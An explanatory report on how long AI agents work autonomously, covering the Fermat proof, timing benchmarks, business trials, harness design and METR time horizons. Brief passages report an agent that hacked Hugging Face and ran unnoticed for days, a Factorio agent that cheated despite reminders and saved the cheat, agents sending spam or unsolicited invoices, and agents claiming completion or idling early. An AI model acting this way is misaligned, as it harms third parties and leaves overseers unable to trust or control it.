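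Anthropic does not say how much of the time agents spent waiting, but its token count suggests that it was probably little. The agents produced about six billion output tokens in 260 hours, or 6,400 a second. Each agent in a team of 100 would have averaged 64 tokens a second, which is roughly the speed at which large models write. Some of the work was redundant because agents proved each card in isolation. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word.

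The eleven days exclude the final checks and the failed attempts, which supplied about 7% of the final proof's non-boilerplate lines. Prove2Me had checked each card separately, so the team recompiled all of them outside the platform the next morning. A day later, the team built the whole proof as one project, which would have failed if any step had been missing or had relied on an extra assumption. Two outside checking programs also accepted the proof. Buzzard called it an "extraordinary" achievement in formalisation but said we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

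### Why machine-checked proof suits long runs

Small errors can ruin a long project if nobody catches them. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong. Over 29,511 steps it would make about 295 mistakes, and the chance of making none would be 0.99²⁹⁵¹¹, or less than one in 10¹²⁸. If Lean rejects each wrong proof immediately, the same error rate adds only about 300 attempts.

Once Lean has accepted a theorem, it doesn't need to be proved again, and any agent can use it without knowing how the proof works. An agent that has forgotten most of the project can look at the tree, find an open statement and continue. The overall goal was always on the top card, so no agent had to remember it for eleven days. Anthropic credits the tree with reducing the effects of memory loss.

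Lean can't check whether the agents have chosen the right statements to prove. If a statement is false, they could spend days looking for a proof that doesn't exist. Other agents reviewed the statements and caught several false ones early, but the reviewers made mistakes too. On the last morning, one agent admitted that it had approved a false lemma, though another agent had found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma. Such mistakes could be quick to fix. On the ninth day, agents found a false statement at about 10 a.m., corrected it, and proved the whole branch that depended on it before 1 p.m.

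The method also works on a smaller scale. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalise Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Few jobs outside mathematics offer such reliable feedback. Optimising a kernel comes close, because a script can measure correctness and speed within minutes. Tests could show that Cursor's migrated code worked in the cases they covered, but people still had to review it. Feedback on a plan that depends on persuading investors or building a factory is slow and ambiguous, and some mistakes can't be undone. The Fermat proof is therefore only weak evidence that agents could keep such a plan on course for eleven days.

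### The reported runs compared

In the table, "not disclosed" means that the developer's account leaves the point out, and "unclear" means that the evidence does not settle it.

| Reported | Job | Length | Agents | Human input | Working or waiting | Check on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Rakuten through Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: new feature for vLLM | 7 hours | apparently one | occasional guidance | not disclosed | 99.9% match with a reference method |
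| September 2025, Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: software application | over 30 hours | not disclosed | minimal oversight | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| November 2025, OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: unspecified tasks | over 24 hours | apparently one | apparently none | not disclosed | the agent's own tests |
| January 2026, Cursor | web browser | close to a week | hundreds | unclear | unclear | unclear |
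| January 2026, Cursor | migration of its own code | over three weeks | unclear | unclear | unclear | automated tests, with review still needed |
| May 2026, Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3.7-Max: chip kernel | about 35 hours | one | none | a tool call every 1.8 minutes on average | evaluation script |
| September 2026, Axios | Claude: zeros of the Riemann zeta function | a day and a half | about 60 subagents | encouragement after a failed first run | unclear | two mathematicians and a formal proof |
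| September 2026, Anthropic | Claude: Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | dozens | comments on priorities | probably mostly working | Lean and two outside checkers |

The growth in these figures comes mainly from teams of agents. The longest run by what appears to be one agent on one job rose only from over 30 hours in September 2025 to about 35 in May 2026. A doubling time fitted to the whole table would therefore reflect larger teams as well as longer runs.

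### Which runs become public

Four of the eight figures in the table first appeared in publicity for a new model. A long run suggests that a model is reliable, so developers have a reason to announce one. They also benefit when their customers announce long runs. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, for example, quotes Cursor's opinion that OpenAI's models are "much better at extended autonomous work".

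Failed runs mostly become public when a success follows. Anthropic described its failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem after Claude completed the proof, and the failed first run on the Riemann hypothesis became known in the same way. The launch announcements for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max don't give the number of attempts. If a company started a hundred 30-hour jobs and only one succeeded, it could truthfully report that its model had worked for 30 hours.

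Records also tend to rise as people start more runs, even if the agents stay the same. If one run in 100,000 lasts longer than a day, the chance of seeing at least one such run is about 10% in 10,000 runs and almost 100% in a million. Use of coding agents grew enormously in 2025 and 2026, so some of the rise in reported lengths would probably have happened even if the models had not improved.

Record runs still show what is possible. Alibaba's kernel run shows that an agent can make measurable progress for more than 30 hours, even if many other attempts failed, but not how often this happens.

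Some long runs may also go unrecorded because nobody wants to announce them or nobody has noticed them. In July 2026, Reuters reported on an OpenAI agent that had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, the activity lasted days, and the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed. That does not establish a week-long run, because the agent might have stopped and restarted, or several instances might have acted in turn.

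## Timed experiments: what agents do when asked or left to keep working

To find out how long an agent would keep working if left alone, researchers have to remove the usual reasons for stopping and time the run.

For AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collected 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks and removed the benchmarks' time limits, so that the agent decided when it was done. The tasks include exam questions, programming, office work on a virtual desktop and small research projects. An external timer recorded the length of each run. The main experiments used Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

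### Run times when nobody asks for a duration

Each agent first did every task with no instruction about time. The median run lasted 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. These runs are much longer than the 45-second median turn in everyday use of Claude Code, probably because benchmark tasks are bigger than most everyday requests.

Models also differ in when they stop working on a task. In a preliminary study, agents had to rebuild programs from their compiled versions and documentation. Sol often stopped after about half an hour, almost regardless of the program, while Claude Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes. Opus 5 scored 96.8% and Sol 82.0%, so Sol probably stopped with useful work left to do.

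The agents were poor at predicting these times. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, and most of the forecasts were too high. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own work will take.

### Asking for a set amount of time

In the main experiment, the researchers added one instruction to each task, asking the agent to work for the full time specified and do its best within it. Each agent did each task three times from scratch, with a different duration each time. The durations usually rose by a factor of four, for example 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. Across all tasks they ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. If an agent stopped early, nobody told it to continue, and a hidden cutoff ended any run that reached twice the longest duration requested for that task.

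Two measures summarise the results. The first, the deviation, is the factor by which an agent typically misses the requested time. For a request *R* and a run of length *T*, the factor is *T*/*R* if the run is too long and *R*/*T* if it is too short. An agent asked to work for an hour misses by a factor of 4 if it stops after 15 minutes or works for four hours. The deviation is the geometric mean of these factors over all runs, so two runs with factors of 4 and 1 give √(4 × 1) = 2. An agent that always worked for exactly the requested time would score 1.

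The within-task slope measures how much an agent's run time changes with the time requested. It is the exponent *b* in *T* ∝ *Rᵇ*, where *T* is the run time and *R* is the requested time, and it is estimated by comparing runs of the same task. With a slope of 1, doubling the requested time doubles the run time, and with a slope of 0 the request has no effect. When the requested time is 16 times as long, Fable, with a slope of 0.24, runs 16⁰·²⁴ ≈ 1.9 times as long, and Astra, with a slope of 0.90, runs 16⁰·⁹⁰ ≈ 12.1 times as long.

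| Agent | On time (within 5%) | Early | Late | Deviation | Within-task slope | Run time if the request is 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 0.24 | 1.9 times longer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 0.58 | 5.0 times longer |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 0.90 | 12.1 times longer |

Comparing runs of the same task matters because the researchers asked agents to work longer on harder tasks, which take longer anyway. Pooling all tasks raises Fable's slope to 0.59, which makes Fable look far more responsive to the requested time than it is.

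Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. It ran too long in 79% of runs with the shortest requested time for each task, and stopped early in 89% of runs with the longest, typically after about a third of the requested time. Sol ran too long on 91% of the shortest requests but was on time for 64% of the longest. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on very short requests, where a single slow step is enough to miss the target.

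A language model has no internal clock, so an agent has to infer the time from timestamps or look it up. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable thought for ten minutes before it first checked a clock. It then paced itself from that reading and answered after 15 minutes. In another experiment, agents estimated how long their finished runs had taken. Sol's estimates were almost exact when its transcript contained the usual time cues, but were typically off by a factor of 5.4 without them.

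### When Fable responds to the request, and whether the harness matters

Fable responded much more to the requested time on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. Its slope was 0.77 on five such benchmarks, including optimisation contests and training a language model, and 0.16 on the other thirteen. On one optimisation problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes, which was less than half the requested time in each case.

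This exception matters for very long runs, because a plan to build a company or gain political influence has no obvious end point. An agent that stops early on a bug fix might persist much longer with such a plan. The five benchmarks support that guess only for computer work that has a measurable score.

Fable and Astra ran in different harnesses, so the researchers also tested Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 tasks, with requests of up to 80 minutes. On these tasks, Fable's slope was 0.07 in Claude Code and 0.23 in Codex. Astra's was 0.78 in Claude Code and 0.92 in Codex. Changing the model therefore moved the slope by about 0.7, compared with about 0.15 for changing the harness.

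The harness still affected how long Fable ran. Its runs in Codex were typically 1.7 times as long as in Claude Code, but it answered slightly fewer exam questions correctly (43 of 54, instead of 48). Some of the difference in run length may come from the outside service used for the swapped runs, since that service alone also changed Fable's timing. The swap provides little evidence about multi-hour runs, where compaction and other parts of the harness matter more.

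Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that an agent could learn to control its run time if its training rewards following instructions about how long to run. They see this ability as a benefit but also a safety concern. As an example, they cite a public investigation of agents, probably from internal OpenAI runs, that used an external signal to find out when their runs would end.

### Lasting for an hour and working for an hour

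A script that only waited for the requested time would score a perfect 1 on both measures. To see whether the agents did more than wait, the researchers read transcripts of runs that had ended on time. They counted an agent as working to the end if its result still changed in the last fifth of the run or if a job it needed was still running.

Of 49 on-time Astra runs on practical tasks, 11 met that standard. In another 24 the agent was re-checking earlier work, and in the other 14 (29%) it explicitly slept after it seemed to have finished. It slept in 9% of all 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, because none of the others, which included exam questions and runs that missed the target, involved sleeping. Fable was on time in only four of the practical runs reviewed, and it worked to the end in all four.

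An agent can therefore keep running for a set period without working for all of it. Re-checking is hard to classify because it may catch a serious mistake or just fill the time. Even with a generous count of useful work, Astra's run time, which was close to the time requested, overstates how long it could usefully work on these tasks.

The longest working time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the agent got the same score with both on nearly two thirds of tasks. The score rose on only 23% to 25% of tasks. One reason is that many tasks are pass-or-fail, so an agent that has already passed can't improve. Extra time can help a lot when there is more to do. On one desktop task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

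### Runs of ten hours and more

AgentTime has little evidence about requests longer than 8.3 hours. Only four of its 222 tasks include them: two from METR, with requests of up to 60 hours, and two that involve training a small language model, with requests of up to 30 hours. Each agent had one run per request. Nine of the 35 runs on these four tasks (26%), counting those with shorter requests, left nothing to grade, compared with about 2% of runs on all other tasks. Either the agent saved no usable result or the result was lost when the run ended, so some of these failures may not have been the agent's fault.

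Other benchmarks have many more long runs, although they set a time limit instead of asking the agent to work for a set period. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,517 public runs from FrontierSWE, a set of large programming tasks with a 20-hour cap. The runs total about 19,400 agent-hours, an average of nearly 13 hours each. Runs of more than ten hours are thus fairly routine when the task is large enough and the harness allows them.

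Even so, 77% of those runs ended before the cap. Zheng and colleagues also studied 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of these runs, the agent stopped on its own, typically after using about a third of its budget. In 87% of those cases, the agent claimed in its final message that the work was complete. Agents checked the clock in only about 10% of all runs.

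Agents tended to stop just after submitting a piece of work, whether or not it had improved their score. To estimate what they gave up by stopping, the researchers compared stopped runs with others by the same model on the same task that had a similar score at the same moment but kept going. By the deadline, the runs that kept going had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. The stopped runs might have gained less, because an agent that continues may have a promising idea that its score doesn't yet reflect. Still, the gains suggest that many agents stop while they still have useful work to do.

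Newer models use more of the available time. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The agents themselves ended 91% of the runs by submitting their work. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used 95% of the limit on average. Fable 5.1 used 65%, and its successor Fable 5.2 used 86%.

However, models that used more of their time did not reliably score higher. Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 54.6%, while the two OpenAI models worked for a larger share of the limit and scored 44.2% and 41.2%. Grok 4.7 used almost as much time as Fable 5.1 but scored 7.0%, compared with Fable 5.1's 29.1%. But when Cole and colleagues ran six of the models with limits from 1/128 of the full time upwards, each model scored higher with longer limits.

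### What happens if the harness does not let the agent stop

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed team, keeps agents working for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. Zheng and colleagues note that its harness does not let an agent end its own run. Agents can submit work and get feedback during the run, and the score is based on their best result so far.

Most of the progress came early. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, 48.1 after six and 51.3 after twelve. The final two hours added 0.4 points. Averaged over many tasks, the scores closely follow the curve

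*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ_d / *t*)^β),

where *S*(*t*) is the score after time *t*, *S*ₘₐₓ is the highest score the curve approaches, *t*ₘᵢ_d is the time at which the score reaches half of that, and β sets how steeply it rises. Suppose that β is 1 and an agent reaches half of its maximum after two hours. It would reach 67% after four hours, 80% after eight and 89% after sixteen, so each doubling of the time adds less than the one before.

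The same kind of curve fitted runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks. A single run may not follow the average, because an agent can make no progress for hours and then suddenly improve. In one 12-hour attempt to reproduce a gravitational-wave analysis, only 27 of the agent's 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score.

A best-so-far score can never fall, so a longer run could look better just because it contains more attempts. To test this, the team gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour runs with only the best score counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the two-hour runs averaged 36.1. The agent was therefore building on its earlier work, which is some of the best evidence that long runs can be productive.

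All of these tasks gave the agent feedback it could use to adjust its approach. Progress seems more fragile without a reliable score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research projects that ran for several days. In one, the agent ruled out six approaches within the first 14 hours, then never revised its approach again, though it had 110 hours left before its original deadline. One of the two agents declared its project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected its paper again.

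Agents can also become less active as a run goes on. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a coding agent often fell into idle loops after a few hours, perhaps because it had lost track of what it was doing. Hourly resets helped.

### Agents left to run a business

Running a business is a harder test because much depends on other people, who reply at their own pace. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent called Saul had 24 hours to grow a small iPhone app for people with irritable bowel syndrome. It had a computer, an email address, control of the app's code and $350. By the end, it had made 1,129 tool calls and processed 320.7 million input tokens. The app had grown from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue.

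Saul made a tool call every 77 seconds on average, more often than the agent that spent 35 hours speeding up Alibaba's chip kernel. But many of these calls were attempts to get past obstacles. Bot detectors blocked it from marketing sites, and the web browser used up the computer's memory, which stopped all progress for three hours. Saul eventually decided to pay a testing service to supply users. *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026) reports that Saul needed three hours of emails to arrange the payment, and that the 24 hours ran out just as the service was ready to send the app to testers.

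The 24-hour run is also weak evidence of the agent's own persistence, because the harness regularly sent it a message telling it to continue. Under its full instructions, the company would be closed unless revenue and users grew substantially, and results after the deadline would earn no credit. Critics quoted by 褚 pointed out that this was a single short run without a comparison, under instructions that rewarded quick tricks. Saul's six price changes in the last 12 hours may therefore reflect the deadline as much as any general weakness in long-term planning.

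Bottleneck Labs gave seven models a computer and $300 each for 72 hours and prompted them to make as much money as they could. Together they made 27,053 tool calls and sent 2,797 emails. They spent about $2,800 on computing and $360 on purchases, and earned nothing except $5 that one agent paid itself. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the time, and one agent, running on a model called Muse, slept for more than 40 hours straight.

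The seven agents probably spent less than a tenth of their time thinking or writing, even allowing for those halted early. Together they produced 7.2 million output tokens, which would take a model about 33 hours at 60 tokens a second. The trial allowed them 504 agent-hours (7 × 72), though some used less because the company halted at least two agents for sending spam or unsolicited invoices. Sleep would account for most of the remaining time, and tool calls for some of it.

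Some of that sleep may have been sensible. An agent that has sent its emails and is waiting for customers may have nothing better to do for several hours. The prompt gave no milestones or particular job, so there was no clear standard for whether an agent should have been busy. One run per model is also too few to show which models are more prone to sleep.

In a later trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three newer models each ran five businesses, and all fifteen lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and lost only $89, the best result of the three. Andon Labs attributed this to Astra "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". An idle agent may therefore still be pursuing its goal, and one can tell only from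 its transcript whether it is waiting deliberately or has lost track of its task.

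## System designs: what ends a run and what passes to the next

Five things can end an agent's run: the model declares the task done, the context window fills up, the run reaches a limit on tokens, time or money, the infrastructure fails, or a person stops the agent. Only the full context window and the infrastructure failure are technical limits, and designers can work around both. The other endings are choices by the people who build or use the system, so a short run may reflect the harness's settings more than the model's abilities.

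### Technical limits and choices

Codex, Claude Code and most other popular agents stop and wait for the user when the model replies without requesting a tool, as Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues explain in *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). This is a design choice, and the harness could instead send the model another message, as GitHub's autopilot mode does.

The context window is a hard limit on each call to the model, but not on the whole run. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) explains that a session fails when the conversation no longer fits in the window. This happens soonest with small models on modest hardware, whose windows usually hold 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, compared with a million for Claude Fable 5. Models also become less reliable well before the window is full. Anthropic describes this decline as gradual, so designers have to choose when to shorten the context.

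Limits on tokens, time and money are also choices, although a budget may reflect how much money someone has. Infrastructure failures are harder to avoid. Nijkamp and colleagues expect every component, including the agent's own sessions, to fail at least once during a task that lasts days. Designers can still decide how much work a failure destroys.

### Compaction and what it loses

*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) describes a typical compaction procedure. When the context reaches a set length, the harness prompts the model to write a handoff summary of its progress, key observations and possible next steps. The agent then continues in a new context containing the original task, the summary and the last few steps. At the next compaction, the model summarises this context, including the old summary. Each cycle makes room for more work, so the context window no longer limits how long a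 run can last.

The summary leaves things out. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), compaction removes 90% to 99% of the tokens, and the model may keep different details each time. A lost detail usually stays lost, because later summaries build on earlier ones. If each compaction had a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail, that detail would have about a 49% chance (0.95¹⁴) of surviving 14 compactions. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

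A harness could avoid this build-up by summarising the full stored history before every call, but Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that this would be slow and expensive. With Claude Fable 5, reading a history of 800,000 tokens would cost $8 and writing a 100,000-token summary would cost another $5. The writing alone would take about 26 minutes.

The timing of compaction matters too. If a harness waits until the context is nearly full, the agent may have been working with outdated or mistaken text for many steps. Compaction at fixed intervals can interrupt a line of reasoning. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a web search in which a badly timed summary erased four facts the agent had already verified, so the agent had to guess.

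In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents can still finish a task after compaction. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted a successful attempt a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, replaced its history with a summary about a tenth as long, and let the agent continue. Twelve models took turns writing the summaries. The agent then finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summaries, which Claude Opus 5 wrote.

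Part of that drop may come from a strict step limit. The agent could take only as many further steps as the original attempt had needed, so even a slightly longer route counted as a failure. The test also covered only one compaction of a fairly short history, whereas a run of several days may go through dozens.

The failures show how a poor summary can indirectly end a run. When a summary left out earlier work, agents often repeated that work until they ran out of actions. When it presented a tentative finding as settled, they were more likely to stop too early.

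Compaction hurt programming less than web search. The agent finished more programming tasks when compaction came later, rising from 64.0% after early compaction to 86.1% after late compaction. For searches, the completion rate fell from 52.9% after early compaction to 34.6% after late compaction. A half-finished program remains on disk, but most search findings exist only in the context. Even without a summary, an agent that had the partly finished code completed between 58% and 72% of the programming tasks.

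Jiang and colleagues propose a more direct measure of what compaction changes. Let *h* be the full history, *h′* the compacted one, and π the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible next tokens. The distortion at each token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

*D*(π(· | *h′*) ‖ π(· | *h*)),

a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It is zero if the agent would choose its next token in exactly the same way with either history. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model to keep the total distortion low as well as to complete its tasks. It scored 4.6 percentage points higher on a search benchmark and 4.3 higher on a programming benchmark than a model trained only to complete tasks. The gains are modest, but they suggest that agents can learn to write summaries that preserve more of what they were going to do.

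### Memory files and scheduled restarts

A memory file stores information outside the context, where a later session can read it, so a harness can clear the context completely and start again. Anthropic needed these resets when it built applications with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model began to wrap up its work as it approached its own estimate of its context limit. Compaction alone did not solve this problem, which the company calls "context anxiety". Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not behave this way, so an Anthropic engineer dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction.

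*Is this machine playing?* shows why a harness might still restart a newer model. Thirteen agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, each spent 30 hours on a simulated island with some blocks, a rock and a ring. They had no assigned task. Compaction alone had not prevented the idle loops mentioned earlier, so the researchers designed the harness to restart every agent once an hour:

1. The harness opened a new session, supplied the agent's memory and sent the message "Begin".
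2. Whenever the agent ended its turn, an automatic reply told it to continue with whatever it wanted to do.
3. Five minutes before the hour was up, the harness told the agent to update its memory files.
4. The harness then cleared the context and returned the island to its original state, but kept the agent's files.

One memory file listed past events, and another held knowledge and techniques. The agents could also save notes and programs. No person intervened during the 30 hours. Some agents occasionally answered the automatic "continue" messages with a single full stop and did nothing on the island, so a run could continue while the agent was idle.

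The memory files affected what the agents could do. Many agents had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produced extra blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files, its average output fell from six towers an hour to two. But the files also preserved mistakes. Another agent had noted, wrongly, that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers once the researchers deleted the note.

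It is unclear why Opus 4.7 needed restarts when the older Opus 4.5 did not. The application builds had a detailed specification and a separate agent to check the results, while the island agents had to find their own reasons to continue. The need for restarts may therefore depend as much on the task as on the model.

Restarts also protect long jobs against failures. In the ten-day research campaign that Nijkamp and colleagues describe, the harness did not let the main agent end a session until the agent had written a checkpoint file. In the next session, the agent read that file first, then the human's standing decisions and the plan. If a session failed, a watchdog program started another from the checkpoint, but it stopped restarting sessions after repeated failures.

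### Budgets, completion tests and timed wake-ups

Prime Agent, an open-source harness, makes the conditions for continuing explicit. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Agent*, describe three controls:

- Autonomous mode sets a budget of turns, tokens or time and runs a completion test after every turn. If the test fails, the agent sees the result and tries again until it passes or the budget runs out.
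- A goal keeps an objective in force from one continuation to the next until the agent marks it complete.
- A heartbeat wakes the agent at set times, for example to check on a slow job.

A goal can produce a very different run length from a completion test, because it leaves the agent to judge when the work is done. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when it is mediocre, and that making a separate evaluator strict is easier than making an agent strict about its own work. Holloran has a separate model review each change his coding agents make, without seeing the reasoning behind it, and an agent can't submit a change until the reviewer finds no issues. Such a test lengthens runs that would have stopped too early, but a test that the agent can't pass would keep it working until the budget ran out.

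With these controls, an agent in Prime Agent spent 85.5 hours finding ways to train a small language model in fewer steps, more than twice as long as Alibaba's 35-hour kernel run. Some of that time must have been spent waiting for training to finish. In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 played Factorio, a game about building automated factories, for seven days. It researched 24 of the game's 196 technologies and showed no sign of stalling, even after a mistake wiped out its early progress. The main agent created 633 subagents, with at most seven active at once.

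Prime Agent keeps the full event history on disk, so an agent can look up details that compaction removed. After a failure, the harness rebuilds the session from saved records "under the same identity". Whether the rebuilt session is the same instance depends on how "instance" is defined.

### Three standards for calling a process one instance

**Unbroken context.** By the strictest standard, an instance lasts only until its context is replaced, so compaction ends it. Beckmann and Butlin offer some support for this view. As a model processes a conversation, it stores internal states that include something like beliefs and plans. If the conversation moves to another server, the same model can recreate almost identical states by rereading the transcript. Compaction removes most of the transcript, so rereading what remains would not restore them. But *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language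 Model Agents* (2026) holds that a model keeps no lasting internal state between calls. If so, the model has to reconstruct its state at each call, even when its context is unbroken.

**One continuing session.** A looser standard allows compaction but not a fresh start. Anthropic likewise says the "same agent" continues after compaction, while a reset starts a "fresh agent". The standard also fits Chalmers' view that we talk to something bound to a thread of memory. Its weakness is that a compaction summary and a handoff file could contain exactly the same words. The model would then receive much the same text in both cases, and only the harness's records would distinguish one session from two.

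The loosest standard counts a process as one instance for as long as its goal and memory survive, however many sessions it takes. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), which tests agents in a series of fresh conversations, treats persistence as a property of an agent's stored state rather than the model's weights. By this standard, an instance could survive a change of model, because an agent may keep its individual history through the change (*Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, 2026).

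The choice of standard changes the length of the same process enormously.

| Process | Unbroken context | One continuing session | Same goal and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island agent with hourly resets | an hour or less | one hour | 30 hours |
| Ten-day research campaign | about 4 hours on average | unclear | 10 days |
| Five-month coding fleet | probably under 5 hours | probably under 5 hours | 5 months |

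The four-hour average for the research campaign comes from dividing its eight days (192 hours) by the 48 stretches that 47 context resets created. It includes time when the agent slept. Some resets were compactions and others were new sessions, but Nijkamp and colleagues do not say how many were of each kind. Holloran does not give session lengths for the coding fleet, but its sessions start four or five hours apart, so they probably end within that time.

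The longest figures also depend on a loose definition of "same goal". The coding fleet has kept the same standing instructions and built up 98 memory notes, some of which correct earlier ones. But Holloran keeps filing new requests, so the tasks keep changing. Even if the five months count as one instance, they consist of hundreds of separate runs. By contrast, nobody directed the island agents, but they had no assigned goal to preserve. Their memory lasted 30 hours, while their projects often changed.

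The catastrophe argument depends on the goal, whatever we call the process. An assigned goal can outlast a context because the harness can supply it again at every restart, as the top card did in the eleven-day Fermat proof. A goal the agent develops on its own disappears at a restart unless something in its files leads the next session to adopt it.

Harmless projects can persist from one session to the next. One island agent drew a different figure with its blocks in each of 25 consecutive hourly sessions, starting each time by reading a list of what it had already made. Bad behaviour can also persist. In another Factorio run, Karten and colleagues found that an agent discovered a way to cheat, used it despite regular reminders not to, and saved it as a skill for later use. Restrictions may be less durable. Nijkamp and colleagues warn that compaction can silently erase them, so an agent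 could keep its goal but lose the limits on how it should pursue it.

Written memory helps overseers because they can read, edit or delete it between sessions. But an agent's own files may not be the only link between runs. In early trials for *Is this machine playing?*, agents came across other runs in progress and began interacting with them.

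## Benchmark measurements: the length of task an AI can complete, in human time

An agent can work on a project for weeks, using notes and restarts, and still be unable to finish it. METR compares AI agents with people to measure how large a job an AI can finish. Its time horizon expresses the size of that job in human working time, usually at a 50% success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that this measure ignores how long the AI takes.

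### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from questions that take a person a second to projects that take more than 20 hours. Each has written instructions and a scoring program, and METR gives people and agents the same instructions. The procedure has five steps:

1. Skilled professionals do each task as fast as they can, typically in about four separate attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people need one hour and four hours, the task's human time is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
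2. If METR has no reliable human timing for a task, a researcher or expert estimates one.
3. The agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, within a limit on tokens and time. The scoring program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. Reviewers check for cheating and for attempts that ran out of tokens, and correct the scores where necessary.
5. METR fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time and reads off where it crosses 50% or 80%.

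The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to the task. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An engineer who already knew the code would probably need less time.

A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. By that rule, most of the 86 hours that Alibaba's model spent checking training records would count as a short task repeated thousands of times.

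### From pass rates to a horizon

The fitted curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, only ratios matter: going from one hour to two reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

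Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a β of 0.6. To find its 80% horizon, set *p* to 0.8, which gives β log₂(*h*/*t*) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Then

*t* = *h* × 2^(−1.39/β) = 40 × 2^(−2.31) ≈ 8 hours.

The same curve predicts a 35% success rate on 80-hour tasks and 99% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. If β were 1.2, the 50% horizon would still be 40 hours, but the 80% horizon would be about 18 hours. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability.

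A β of 0.6 is realistic. METR first estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for an 80% success rate (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), which implies a β of about 0.56.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gave it the same kind of job every day might therefore see it succeed every time or never.

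The 80% horizon is also not fully independent of the 50% horizon, since both come from one curve with two adjustable parameters. METR acknowledges that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent improves on hard tasks, because the better results flatten the whole curve.

A model's 50% horizon can fall even when its results improve. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) took the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and counted every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The few failures on short tasks had flattened the fitted curve of success rate against task length, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

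### The estimates so far

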